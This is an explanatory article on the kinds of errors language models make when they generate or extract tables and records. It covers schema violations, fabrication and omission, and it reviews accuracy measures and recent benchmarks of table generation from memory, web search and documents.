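# Errors in tables and records generated by language models: types, detection and effects on data analysis

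## What a generated table is and the ways it can be wrong

A generated table is a set of records written by a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text, which can represent a table by using commas, bars or brackets to separate the cells. Companies and researchers now use them to read invoices into accounting systems, fill in medical records and turn folders of PDF files into databases. The output nearly always has the right format, with the requested columns and recognizable dates, but some of the values are wrong.

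A record, or row, holds the values that describe one thing, such as a company or a flight. Each named value is a field, or cell. A key is the field that uniquely identifies a record, such as a company's registration number. Some tables need a key made of two fields. In *Ko-WideSearch*, Jeong (2026) asked web-searching models for the elected head of each of 17 Korean provinces in two elections, so identifying one of the 34 rows requires both the province and the election.

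### How a model writes a table

A model writes text in order, one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nothing in this procedure corresponds to a column. The table is one long line of tokens, so the cell above the current one is further back in that line, and the wider the table, the further back it is. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) reports this difficulty in models that had to plant realistic errors in tables. The models handled linear text more easily than dependencies between rows and columns, and sometimes made illogical substitutions across them. A model produces ratios and totals by the same procedure, so unless it works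 out the calculation first or can run code, it writes digits that are likely in that position.

Much generated data comes as JSON, a text format for records made of named fields, which may contain lists and further records:

```
{"id": "C1", "name": "Arden Tools", "country": "Germany",
 "currency": "EUR", "revenue_usd_m": 420, "employees": 2100,
 "revenue_per_employee_usd": 200000}
```

A value in quotation marks is text, and digits without quotation marks are a number. The word null without quotation marks means there is no value.

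A schema specifies which fields a record must have and the data type of each. The schemas in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) also set a fixed pattern for identifiers, lists of permitted categories, maximum text lengths and ranges for numbers. A program called a validator compares the output with the schema, and output that passes is schema-valid. Some services also use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema while the model is writing. JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, cannot express a rule that ties two fields together, such as a count that must match the length of a list, so checking such a rule requires extra code.

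### Four tasks and what "correct" means in each

A model asked to list US counties with their areas, without documents or a search tool, has to recall the table from memory. The table is correct if its contents are true of the world. Satriani, Veltri and colleagues (2025) set this task in *RelationalFactQA* and compared the answers with reference tables. They used only stable facts, excluding prices and user reviews because a reference table for those would go out of date.

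In extraction, by contrast, the model fills in a table from a document it is given, such as revenue and headcount from an annual report. A cell is correct if it matches the document, even if the document contains a misprint. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for generated text in general. It reserves "factuality" for agreement with an outside authority and uses "hallucination" for disagreement with what the model had access to, either its input or its training data. On these definitions, a model can write something false without hallucinating, and can hallucinate something true. Two people may disagree about whether a cell is correct because one is checking it against the document and the other against the facts.

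In copying, other software has already produced the right records and the model only has to reproduce them. Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, studied a commercial travel assistant whose search tools return rows of flights. In one version of the system, the model retypes these rows for the customer, and its output is correct if it is identical to the tool's. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Values, Wrong Places*, tested a similar task, in which the model regroups a flat list of records into a hierarchy of schools and classes. A short program can do this, and there is exactly one right answer.

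The remaining task is to invent a synthetic dataset on request, such as a thousand patients for testing a billing system. No cell has a true value, so a cell can mislead only if someone mistakes it for an observation. The data can still fail to fit the request: records may break the schema, patients may leave hospital before they arrive, or ages may not be spread as they are in a real population. For this reason, Satriani and colleagues separate such plausible data from factual data.

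### A running example

Suppose a document describes six fictitious companies and a model has to extract them. Currency means the official currency of the country. The document gives no headcount for Farrow Mills, so its last two fields are null. The correct table is:

| id | name | country | currency | revenue (USD million) | employees | revenue per employee (USD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Arden Tools | Germany | EUR | 420 | 2100 | 200000 |
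| C2 | Belmar Foods | Brazil | BRL | 96 | 1600 | 60000 |
| C3 | Corvane Shipping | Norway | NOK | 310 | 620 | 500000 |
| C4 | Dunmore Paper | Canada | CAD | 75 | 500 | 150000 |
| C5 | Eskel Software | Germany | EUR | 18 | 120 | 150000 |
| C6 | Farrow Mills | India | INR | 54 | null | null |

The model returns this, with the nine wrong cells in bold:

| id | name | country | currency | revenue (USD million) | employees | revenue per employee (USD) |
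|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Arden Tools | Germany | EUR | 420 | 2100 | 200000 |
| C2 | Belmar Foods | **Canada** | BRL | 96 | 1600 | 60000 |
| C3 | Corvane Shipping | Norway | **kroner** | **310000** | 620 | 500000 |
| C4 | Dunmore Paper | **Brazil** | CAD | **57** | 500 | 150000 |
| C5 | Eskel Software | Germany | **CHF** | 18 | **"120"** | 150000 |
| C6 | Farrow Mills | India | INR | **null** | **450** | null |

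The schema demands all seven fields, three capital letters for the currency, and numbers or null in the last three columns.

| Error type | In the example | What a schema validator does |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output | None planted; a lost closing bracket would be one | Never gets to the fields, because parsing fails |
| Schema violation | "kroner" for NOK | Rejects it |
| Wrong data type | "120" as text | Rejects it, or converts it |
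| Wrong value | 57 for 75 | Passes it |
| Fabrication | 450 employees at Farrow Mills | Passes it |
| Omission | Farrow Mills without its revenue | Passes it |
| Wrong unit or scale | 310 million entered in thousands | Passes it |
| Value in the wrong row | Brazil and Canada exchanged | Passes it |
| Contradiction between rows | Germany with EUR in C1 and CHF in C5 | Passes it |

So a strict validator catches two of the nine wrong cells. Extra code that divides revenue by employees and compares the result with the last column would catch two more, the 310000 and the 57, but it would not flag Belmar Foods.

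### The error types outside the example

Unparseable output often has a trivial cause. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) found in *ExtractBench*, Contextual AI's test of document extraction, that some models left a comma before a closing bracket, which JavaScript allows but strict JSON does not. Other models ran out of space in the middle of a record. In Verma's tests of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026, the most common failure was JSON inside a code fence, the row of backticks that chatbots put around code for display. Removing the fence repaired only 48% of the 681 cases. The rest also had schema errors that the parse error had hidden.

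A record can violate its schema without being false. Verma's schema required identifiers to begin with a lower-case letter. For an entity named after its street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned 888_7th_avenue, which matches the name but begins with a digit. In *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset on cold-spray coating that a language model helped extract from research articles, the violations were dropped fields and field names that were not in the schema. A field with such a name may still hold the value the researchers wanted.

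Whether a value with the wrong data type is rejected depends largely on the validator. "42" in quotation marks is text, and a strict validator rejects it where the schema requires a number. Verma's validator, the Python library Pydantic in its default mode, can convert between types, so the text "120" can enter the database as the number 120. That conversion is harmless, but a later section covers cases where conversion does damage.

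Wrong values and fabrications look alike in a table, so telling them apart requires checking the source. A wrong value alters one that the source gives. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting whose participants put the age of their target market at "15 to 35 years", which a model recorded as "25 to 35". A fabrication, like the 450 employees above, fills a field for which the source gives no value. An omission leaves out something the source contains. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), a model listed every row of a table it had been given except the one for "Oct 23".

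A single misread character can change a number's scale. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (2026) lists swapped decimal separators among the faults common in tables taken from documents or typed by hand. If the comma in 12,742 is read as a decimal point, the number becomes a thousand times smaller. The paper also lists values that shift up, down or sideways into a neighbouring cell. Zhang and colleagues describe a wrong-row error in which a student in Class 1 appears under Class 2 with name and grade intact. Every value in the file is genuine, but any program that counts students per class will get two classes wrong.

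### Present, null and missing

An empty-looking field can mean several things, and Ferguson and colleagues separate three states. A field is *present* when it holds a value, *null* when the output states explicitly that there is none, and *missing* when the field does not appear at all. Setting these against the source sorts the errors:

| | Output present | Output null | Output missing |
|---|---|---|---|
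| Source has a value | Correct, or a wrong value | Omission | Omission |
| Source has none | Fabrication | Correct | No false value, but a schema violation if the field is compulsory |

The Farrow Mills row has an omission and a fabrication in adjacent cells, with a null where the document gives 54 and a 450 where the document gives no value. A scorer that only counts filled cells would miss both errors because the count stays the same. The errors also do different harm, since fabrication adds false information to a dataset and omission removes true information.

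Null and missing values are hard to interpret without the source. When fields were missing from the output, either because the article didn't give the information or because the model had overlooked it, *HUGO-CS* sent the affected articles for manual relabelling. CSV (comma-separated) files make this worse because they represent both null and missing values as empty cells. A model can also only return null if the schema permits it. *PhantomFill* (2026) found models inventing entries when a field was compulsory and offered no way to answer "no evidence".

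### Measures of accuracy

Four measures cover most of the literature. In the formulas, "expected" refers to the correct table, and null counts as a value.

| Measure | Formula | Score of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Value accuracy | expected fields whose generated value matches ÷ all expected fields | 33/42 = 78.6% |
| Cell-level F1 | 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P = shared cells ÷ generated cells and R = shared cells ÷ expected cells | 35/42 = 83.3% |
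| Tuple similarity | expected rows that appear in the output with every cell right ÷ all expected rows | 1/6 = 16.7% |
| Perfect-record rate | records or documents with every field right ÷ all records or documents | 1/6 by row, 0/1 by document |

P is precision, the share of the output that is correct, and R is recall, the share of the correct content that appears in the output. F1 is their harmonic mean and falls when either does. Here P and R are equal because both tables have 42 cells. Cell-level F1 comes out higher than value accuracy because it doesn't check which row a value is in. Satriani and colleagues ignore the rows when they compute it, and the figure above matches cells only by value and column. Canada and Brazil both belong in the country column, so swapping them does not lower F1. Tuple similarity, which Satriani and colleagues report alongside F1, requires the values of a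 row to appear together.

Papers use different names for the same measure and sometimes similar names for different ones. Singh and colleagues call a flawless document a "perfect response", and *WideSearch* (2025), a test of tables compiled from the web, uses "success rate" for the same idea. Item-level F1 counts individual cells in *WideSearch* and in *A-MapReduce* (2026), which writes out the formulas. Jeong's "Item-F1" counts row keys, so it measures whether the model found the right entities. In June 2026 Jeong reported a web agent with an Item-F1 of 92.8 and a Row-F1 of 53.7, which means that the agent found nearly all the entities but got just over half of the rows entirely right.

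Whole-table scores are lower than cell scores mostly because the probabilities of each cell being right multiply. If each cell is right with probability p and errors are independent, a table of n cells is flawless with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, a seven-cell row is flawless 93% of the time, the 42-cell table above 66%, and a 100-cell table about 37%. For 100-cell tables to be flawless 95% of the time, each cell would have to be right 99.95% of the time.

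Real errors are not independent, though. Zhang and colleagues ran controlled tests on open-weight models of 4 to 31 billion parameters and found that 98.6% of the misplaced values they could trace had moved with the rest of their record. They counted 6,293 of these whole-record moves, while independent errors would be expected to produce about 0.06. If a model generates tables of ten rows and ten columns, and one row in a hundred is entirely wrong while the rest are correct, cell accuracy is again 99%, but about 90% of the tables have no errors. A user therefore cannot work out from cell accuracy alone how many tables need repair.

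How strictly to score a table depends on who uses it. Hoang, who works on the travel assistant, gives an answer no credit if the number of rows is wrong, because a customer cannot book a flight that was dropped without warning. When Gemini 2.5 Flash retyped the rows, 45.7% of answers were entirely right (November 2026). With partial credit, the same answers scored 82.7%. The strict rule compared only rows it could pair with a correct one, so an answer with the right number of rows but some wrong flights could pass as perfect. Hoang fixed this and rescored everything, and the retyped tables did slightly worse.

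### Right answers that count as wrong

All these formulas count matches, and the simplest rule is exact matching, which requires two values to be identical character for character. In a worked example from Singh and colleagues, a model gives a film director's nationality as "United States" where the answer key has "American", so it gets only two fields out of three right. They acknowledge that exact matching marks some faithful answers wrong, such as an ISBN without the prefix "ISBN:". Some of the errors in any exact-match score are therefore differences of wording.

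One remedy is to put both values in a common format before comparing them. Jeong noticed that a naive comparison would mark "12,742 km" wrong against "12742", and built a comparator that strips thousands separators and trailing units and matches dates at the coarser precision of the two. Satriani and colleagues convert "1K" to 1000, then accept text that differs by up to 10% of its length and numbers within 10%. Lenient comparisons can also accept wrong values. A comparator that discards units would accept 12,742 miles as a match for 12,742 km. The 10% tolerance would accept the wrong cell that Satriani and colleagues use to illustrate their subject, which gives 8,500 square miles for Maricopa County, Arizona, 7.8% less than the 9,224 the model gives when asked separately.

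Ferguson and colleagues specify a separate comparison rule for each field in the schema. Identifiers must match exactly, amounts of money may differ by 0.1%, and for names a second language model judges whether "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" are the same firm. This approach seems sounder, because a tolerance that suits a land area would be wrong for an invoice number, but it makes the score depend on another model's judgement.

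Rows must be paired before their cells can be compared, and the pairing method can matter more than the matching rule. Singh and colleagues pair list items by position. Suppose a model leaves Arden Tools out of the running example and gets the other five companies entirely right. Pairing by position compares Belmar Foods with Arden Tools, Corvane with Belmar Foods, and so on, so only one of the 42 cells matches, by chance. If the rows are paired by id instead, 35 of the 42 cells match.

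Pancholi, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *TabXEval*, make pairing a separate stage. Their method first aligns rows and columns by exact text, then has a language model align what is left, such as abbreviated headings or a table turned on its side. Only then does it compare cells, sorting the differences into missing, extra and partial and recording their size. A table in metres set against one in yards thus shows up as a change of unit, where exact matching would fail every distance. The score adds up weighted errors, so lower is better. In their worked example the correct table has five rows and five columns, and the candidate lacks a row, has a column too many and gets one date wrong by two days:

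- missing row: 0.9 × 1 × 1/5 = 0.18
- extra column: 1 × 0.9 × 1/5 = 0.18
- partly wrong cell: 0.8 × 0.8 × 1/25 × 0.36 ≈ 0.009

The total is about 0.37. In each line, the first two factors are weights for the kind of element and the kind of error, and the fraction is the share of the table affected. The 0.36 reflects how far off the date is. The user sets the weights, and here a lost row counts about twenty times as much as the wrong date. That ratio may suit a league table but be quite wrong for a list of loan maturities.

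Pancholi and colleagues tested the method on 50 tables, each with five damaged versions that experts ranked from best to worst. The method's rankings had a correlation of 0.44 with the experts' when it used GPT-4o and 0.30 when it used Gemini 2.0 Pro. The best existing measure also reached 0.30. The method matches human judgement better than treating a table as running text does, but still only loosely. It is also costly to run and handles nested headings poorly. Like every other measure discussed here, it needs a correct table to compare against.

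## Tables written from the model's memory

Without a document or a search tool, a model can fill a table only from its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It also has to determine when the list is complete. A cell can therefore be wrong or missing because the model never learned the fact, because it learned the fact but failed to recall it when filling the cell, or because it stopped writing too soon. These causes need different remedies, and much of the research on tables written from memory tries to tell them apart.

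In May 2025 Satriani and colleagues tested nine models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.1, with 696 questions on subjects such as Nobel laureates, chemical elements and airports. The correct answers were tables averaging 27 rows and 5 columns. Three quarters of the tables had eight rows or fewer, but a few very long ones raised the average. The software kept asking for more rows until the model returned an empty reply.

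GPT-4.1 achieved both the best cell-level F1 (0.693) and the best tuple similarity (0.247), but with different prompting methods. So at best, about a quarter of the expected rows were correct in every cell, even though numbers within 10% counted as correct.

The 0.693 came from a method in which the model writes out the underlying data and ordinary code then filters it. This method raised cell F1 for all nine models compared with a plain question, but it did little for whole rows, and GPT-4.1's tuple similarity fell from 0.247 to 0.174. Code can apply a condition such as "born after 1950" without error, but if the model has written the wrong birth year, the code will keep or drop the wrong laureate. With this method, GPT-4.1's average of F1 and tuple similarity was 0.995 on questions with no condition and 0.382 on questions with a numerical condition. The first figure is rough because only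 ten questions had no condition.

### Why accuracy falls as a table widens

The central experiment used the 23 footballers in Italy's squad for Euro 2016. The full table had 57 columns: surname, date of birth, shirt number, and six statistics for each of nine seasons. Satriani and colleagues first asked for surnames alone, then for surnames and birth dates, and so on up to all 57 columns. Each time they scored only the surnames. Adding columns doesn't change who was in the squad, so the score should have stayed the same. GPT-4.1 scored 1.0 when asked for one column and 0.516 when asked for 53.

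The paper's introduction gives a steeper fall, from 1.0 to 0.2 as the number of columns rises from one to fifty. It also states that the position of the scored column makes no difference, but in a 30-column table in the appendix, surnames were most accurate when they came first and less accurate as they moved towards the middle. Wider tables do worse in both accounts, but 0.516 is the safer number to quote because the appendix explains how it arose.

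The model gave the wrong area for Maricopa County in a table but the right one when asked separately. Its parameters were the same both times, so the fact cannot have been missing from them. Satriani and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is often composing facts into a table rather than storing them.

That argument works for Maricopa County, but that is one cell, and the larger results have other possible explanations. When the researchers asked only for US counties and their states, the answers were nearly perfect. When they added the area column, the model returned only 51 of the 3,246 counties. Of those 51, three paired the county with the wrong state and 40 had the wrong area. Nearly all of the errors were therefore missing rows, which could also have lowered the surname score, because F1 drops when a player is absent as well as when a name is wrong. A table of 23 rows and 53 columns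 has 1,219 cells, and a model that stops early or reaches its output limit leaves out surnames it could easily have written. A model that lacks a reserve goalkeeper's statistics may also leave out his whole row, so a gap in one column would remove correct values from others. Counting absent surnames separately from wrong ones would help to test these explanations.

Single questions give better evidence that models fail to produce facts they hold. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the article. Two of these questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of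 where the band first played. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. When allowed to reason first, reasoning models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

Direct recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many facts from the least-read fifth of pages (94.5%) as from the most-read fifth (99.5%), but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-read pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-read. The study did not test tables, but a model that writes a table straight out cannot reason between cells. The Maricopa error may therefore be an ordinary recall failure that a table makes more likely, rather than a separate weakness with tables.

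Some facts are missing from the model's memory, especially in specialized fields. *TeleTables* (2026) has 500 multiple-choice questions about tables in mobile-network standards. Among the open-weight models tested in January 2026, no general-purpose model got more than 40.6% right from memory, while general-purpose models reached 85% to 92% when given the table. Wikipedia facts are a favourable case, and a model should not be expected to have stored 95% of a company's parts catalogue.

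### Asking for a table, a row or a cell

Asking for one cell at a time should fix the errors if models fail only at assembling facts into a table. Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, using WikiTabGen, a set of 119 Wikipedia tables. They used 19 tables to develop their prompts and scored eight models on the other 100, which averaged 78 rows and 7 columns. One of the tables lists the long jumper Susen Tiedtke's results in ten rows, with the year and competition as the key and the venue and finishing position as the other columns.

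| Method | What the model writes | Number of calls | Calls for the Tiedtke table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | Everything at once | 1 | 1 |
| Row by row | The list of keys, then one row per call | rows + 1 | 11 |
| Cell by cell | The list of keys, then one cell per call | rows × non-key columns + 1 | 21 |

The table gets one row for each key the model lists, so it may have the wrong number of rows. A table of average size with a single key column would take 79 calls to generate row by row and 469 cell by cell. The total output is about the same length whether or not the table is split, but splitting it requires far more input because every call repeats the description of the table.

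These are the F1 scores of the four best models, in percent:

| Model | Full table | Row by row | Cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.4 | 22.1 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o | 17.9 | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.1 | 20.5 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.4 | 21.6 | 20.2 |

The comparison behind these scores accepts cells of similar meaning. With exact matching the best score was 23.4%.

Cell-by-cell prompting did worse than row-by-row prompting for all four models, despite the extra calls. Perhaps one cell in a row, such as a venue, helps the model recall another, such as the result. Splitting the task did improve the list of rows. GPT-4o found 35.8% of the correct keys when it had to write the full table and 53.9% when it had to write only the keys. This is consistent with models cutting long tables short, and so is the fact that all four had higher precision than recall on full tables.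 Splitting may therefore help more on larger tables. For Llama 3.1 405B, the full-table method did better on tables of 101 to 250 cells, and the row-by-row method did better on larger ones.

Berkovitch and colleagues then supplied the correct keys and asked the models to fill in the rest row by row. On exact matching, Llama 3.1 405B's overall F1 rose from 20.7% to 45.5%, but much of that gain is automatic because the supplied keys count as correct cells. F1 for the other cells is more useful, and it rose from 14.1% to 30.9%. Assembling the table cannot be the whole problem here, since the model got well under half of the remaining cells right even with the correct list of rows and a separate call for each.

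The two benchmarks' results probably differ because their tables contain different kinds of facts. Far more documents give the area of a large county than a long jumper's placing at a 1993 indoor championship. Berkovitch and colleagues found that F1 rose with the number of people who read the Wikipedia page, except for a dip among the most popular pages, which they attributed to census tables. Satriani and colleagues found no effect of popularity, but they had chosen subjects that a model was likely to have seen in training.

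Numbers were harder than text in WikiTabGen. Its columns were 62% numbers or dates, and F1 tended to fall as the share of such columns rose. In the tests by Satriani and colleagues, this was mainly a weakness of small models. When asked plain questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.134 on purely numerical answers and 0.301 on purely textual ones, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.511 and 0.515. The scoring rules may explain part of the difference, since exact matching in WikiTabGen allows numbers to be off by 0.1%, not 10%.

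WikiTabGen's scoring also counts a row's cells only if the row's key matches the correct one, so a slight difference in a competition's name can disqualify the whole row. When Berkovitch and colleagues included one correct example row in the prompt, full-table scores rose by 2.6 to 5.1 percentage points, not counting the example itself. The example supplies few facts about the other rows, but it shows how to write the names and dates. Some of the original errors were therefore probably differences of format, and 25.4% somewhat understates what the models could recall.

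Splitting a question by subject matter is more promising. Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026), in *REAP*, used a 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral Small in an August 2026 competition that allowed no search or further training. To list the winners of an award, the model answered one general prompt, four prompts covering different periods and one covering less prominent winners. To list a country's neighbours, it went through the four compass directions. It also reasoned before answering and could return an empty list.

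On the validation questions, the full method raised F1 from 0.43 to 0.65 compared with asking directly. Without splitting, it reached 0.59, so most of the gain came from the other steps. For awards, F1 was 0.25 with splitting and 0.00 without it, though there were only ten awards. Scores for the areas of islands, lakes and regions rose from 0.55 to 0.82 when the model could reason before answering. Since the model's parameters stayed the same, the improvement must come from better recall or fewer formatting failures. Scores for stadium capacities remained low, at 0.23 in the official test, partly because the model confused stadiums with larger ones with similar names.

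Both table benchmarks tested models that developers have since replaced, so their May 2025 scores do not show what current models can do. The 2026 results on single facts suggest that stronger models now store most well-documented facts, and that reasoning before answering helps them recall many of the facts they would otherwise miss. The improvement in a 50-column table also depends on whether the model finishes it.

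### Recalled data against reference works

In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) compared the output of GPT-4.1 mini with three reference sources in March 2026. The model filled in one record at a time, so the errors were not caused by very wide tables. The largest test checked records for 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850 against Wikidata, an open database. A second test used 50 publications on COVID-19 from the bibliographic database Dimensions.

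| Field | F1 |
|---|---|
| Publication: type | 0.70 |
| Philosopher: country of citizenship | 0.586 |
| Publication: date | 0.39 |
| Philosopher: date of death | 0.217 |
| Philosopher: date of birth | 0.214 |
| Philosopher: place of birth | 0.136 |
| Philosopher: who influenced them | 0.103 |
| Publication: DOI | 0.01 |

The model did best where there were few possible answers or where the prompt contained a clue, such as the year of publication when the model had to give the full date. It did worst on the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, which it cannot work out from the title. A DOI written from memory is usable only after someone has looked it up, and the same check seems sensible for company registration numbers and similar identifiers.

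The study's headline result is a "hallucination rate" above 93% for every field about the philosophers. This rate appears to cover only the values that did not match Wikidata, and to be the share of those that also did not match a second database, DBpedia. It cannot be the share of all values that were wrong, because the rate for country of citizenship is 97.4%, yet 58.5% of the countries the model gave matched Wikidata. If the rate covers only the unmatched values, about 40% of all the countries were unconfirmed. Even the share of unconfirmed values may overstate the errors, particularly for influences, because a true value that neither database lists counts as a hallucination.

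The 50 publications cited 654 works in total. The model returned 53 citations, and none for 36 of the publications. Boudourides reports a recall of 8.1% (53 divided by 654), but this is the highest the recall could be, because it counts every returned citation as correct. A limit of 1,024 tokens per reply may have cut some of the longer lists short.

In the third test, the model had to reproduce the word lists under 30 headings of the 1911 edition of Roget's Thesaurus. F1 was below 0.05 for every part of speech. A model asked to reconstruct a particular old source can therefore produce text of the right kind that contains almost none of the original content. The score is a poor measure of factual accuracy, however, because a valid modern synonym counts as a fabrication if it is not in the 1911 text.

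### What web search changes

A search tool lets the model read a value before writing it. *WideSearch* is designed to test this ability separately from memory, so it excludes any question that a model could answer completely without tools. Its 200 questions require tables that average 939 cells in English and 2,001 in Chinese. In September 2025 the best item-level F1 was 62.2%, from a team of agents running Claude Sonnet 4. The highest share of entirely correct tables was 5.1%, from a similar team running OpenAI's o3, though the version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026 gives 7%. People working alone, using any tools they liked, reached an item-level F1 of 82.4% and got 20% of the tables entirely correct, but they attempted only 20 of the questions.

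Scores rose quickly after that. On August 11, 2026, OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models, reported an item-level F1 of 84.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol with a budget of 25 search turns, slightly above the human score from the year before. At that level, a table of 939 cells would still have roughly 150 wrong or missing cells if precision and recall were equal.

Jeong shows where such errors occur in smaller tables, using Korean questions and models from the first half of 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the right set of rows in 18% of tasks. In another 66% it found the rows but got at least one cell wrong, and in the remaining 16% the whole table was correct. Longer tables were no harder, with Row-F1 across all the systems at 35.4 for tables of 8 to 15 rows and 35.0 for tables of more than 30. Tables recalled from memory became less accurate as they grew, but agents may avoid this because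 they can look up each row separately.

The systems that searched most did not do best. Qwen3.6 made 66 tool calls per table and had a Row-F1 of 16, while GPT-5.5 was among the leaders with 33 calls. This compares different models, so more searching may still help a given model. OpenRouter's best result came from the largest of the three search budgets it tried. But once an agent has found the right rows, as Claude Opus 4.7 usually had, its remaining task is to get each value correctly from a page into its cell.

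## Records extracted from documents

After an agent has found the right web page, or an accounting system has received an invoice, the model must copy each value from the page into its field. It does not have to recall the values, because they are on the page, but errors can still arise when the software reads the page, when the model looks for a value and when it writes the record.

### From page to record

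A parser can transcribe a document's pages into text for the model, using optical character recognition (OCR) for scans, or a model that accepts images can read the pages directly. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), who work for the extraction company LlamaIndex, show how several systems read a poor scan listing the parties to a bankruptcy. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, lost the spaces in a firm's name and returned "ALTONORTHPOINT,LP". Lift 9B, a small open-weight model, changed "Philadelphia Pike" to "Philadelphia Pkwy". The second error is harder to notice because it looks like a real address.

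The user also supplies a schema, usually with a description of what belongs in each field. The description matters because a page often contains several values of the same kind. For example, an invoice may have separate numbers for the vendor, the customer and the account.

The model then has to find the right value. On a one-page statement of health-insurance claims, GPT-5.4 Nano returned the column heading "RECIPIENT NAME" as the name of two patients. It also gave $716 as the allowed amount for both claims, although the second claim's was $696.

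Finally, the model writes the JSON token by token, and it may stop early or produce invalid syntax. A plain model does all of this in one call. Commercial extraction services usually parse the document before extracting the fields. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code can reopen the file, write a script to read a table and check the result before they finish.

### What lay behind a pass rate of 4.6%

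Ferguson and colleagues published a benchmark in February 2026 with 35 PDFs of five kinds and 12,867 values that people extracted by hand. Their employer, Contextual AI, had no model in the test. They ran six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic once on each PDF, and 107 of the 210 attempts (51%) produced valid output. Only 4.6% of fields passed.

| Documents | Average pages | Fields in schema | Levels of nesting | Tokens in correct JSON | Valid outputs | Fields passed |
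|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 137 | 13 | 3 | 883 | 40 of 60 | 56.3% |
| Sports results | 3 | 12 | 6 | 3,416 | 27 of 30 | 12.5% |
| Résumés | 3 | 31 | 4 | 3,222 | 26 of 42 | 18.4% |
| Research papers | 42 | 16 | 5 | 25,366 | 14 of 36 | 20.8% |
| Company financial filings | 60 | 369 | 4 | 24,418 | 0 of 42 | 0% |

The 4.6% pass rate is a poor measure of how often models misread a value, because an invalid output scored zero on every field in its schema. No model produced a valid output for any of the seven financial filings. Their schema has 369 fields, so those seven documents supplied 84% of all the fields scored. Without them, the pass rate is 28.0%.

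Even the zero scores for the filings are hard to interpret. In 20 of the 42 attempts, the fault was a comma before a closing bracket, which a simple repair program could remove. Nobody scored the values in those outputs, so their accuracy is unknown. In another 19 attempts, the model returned nothing.

The pass rate also treats a whole list as one field. For sports results, nine in ten outputs were valid but the pass rate was only 12.5%, because a list of athletes could fail for differences in structure even when most of its names and times were right.

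Ferguson and colleagues report 72.9% accuracy among valid outputs alone, but they warn that this sample is biased towards easy documents. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on this measure, 80.4%, but ten of its 13 valid outputs were credit agreements. The 72.9% figure also doesn't match the paper's own counts, in which 844 of the 1,874 schema fields in the 107 valid outputs passed (45%). It may be an average of partial scores instead of the share of fields that passed.

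Output length accounts for the failures in the table better than document length or nesting. Credit agreements are by far the longest documents, but their outputs are short. The paper attributes the 20 invalid outputs from the two Claude models to Anthropic's 100-page limit on PDFs, and the other four models produced valid JSON for every agreement. Sports results have the deepest nesting but also the highest share of valid outputs. Research papers need only 16 fields, but one is the reference list, which can exceed 100 entries, and only 39% of the outputs were valid.

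Longer outputs are more likely to be rejected, because a strict parser rejects the whole record for a single syntax error, such as a stray comma. If a model made one such error every 25,000 tokens on average, an output of 883 tokens would have about a 97% chance of containing none, and an output of 25,000 tokens about a 37% chance. Long outputs can also exceed the service's maximum length.

Ferguson and colleagues call output length the dominant predictor in some places and the number of fields in the schema in others, but five kinds of document are too few to separate the two. Filings and research papers require outputs of similar length, yet only extraction from the filings failed every time, so having very many fields probably adds difficulty beyond that of output length. The paper also gives a much lower token count for the filings, about 2,900 each. That seems too low, because each filing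 has about 1,300 values, leaving only about two tokens for each value with its field name and punctuation.

### Accuracy on short records

Two other benchmarks from early 2026 used much shorter records, so most models had little trouble with the format. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, February 2026) tested 22 open-weight models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, with GPT-4o for comparison. Its 995 test cases are office emails, such as sick notes and IT support requests, with about five to nine values each. GPT-4o generated each record and then wrote an email containing it, and the researchers corrected or removed cases where the two did not match.

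The best models, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, both had a field score of 0.96 and a document score of 0.52. The document score is roughly the share of emails with every field right. The field score gives partial credit for similar text, so some errors are hard to see in it. But some of the imperfect records are probably harmless. The schema for support requests includes a description of the problem, and a good paraphrase will not match the reference text exactly.

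Tenckhoff and colleagues conclude that the prompting method matters more than the size of the model. When the software asked only for JSON, the models produced 2,271 perfect records in total. When the prompt included the schema and an example, they produced 7,791. But this comparison exaggerates the effect of prompting, because a model without the schema has to guess the field names. Among the three methods that put the schema in the prompt, the totals ranged only from 6,800 to 7,791.

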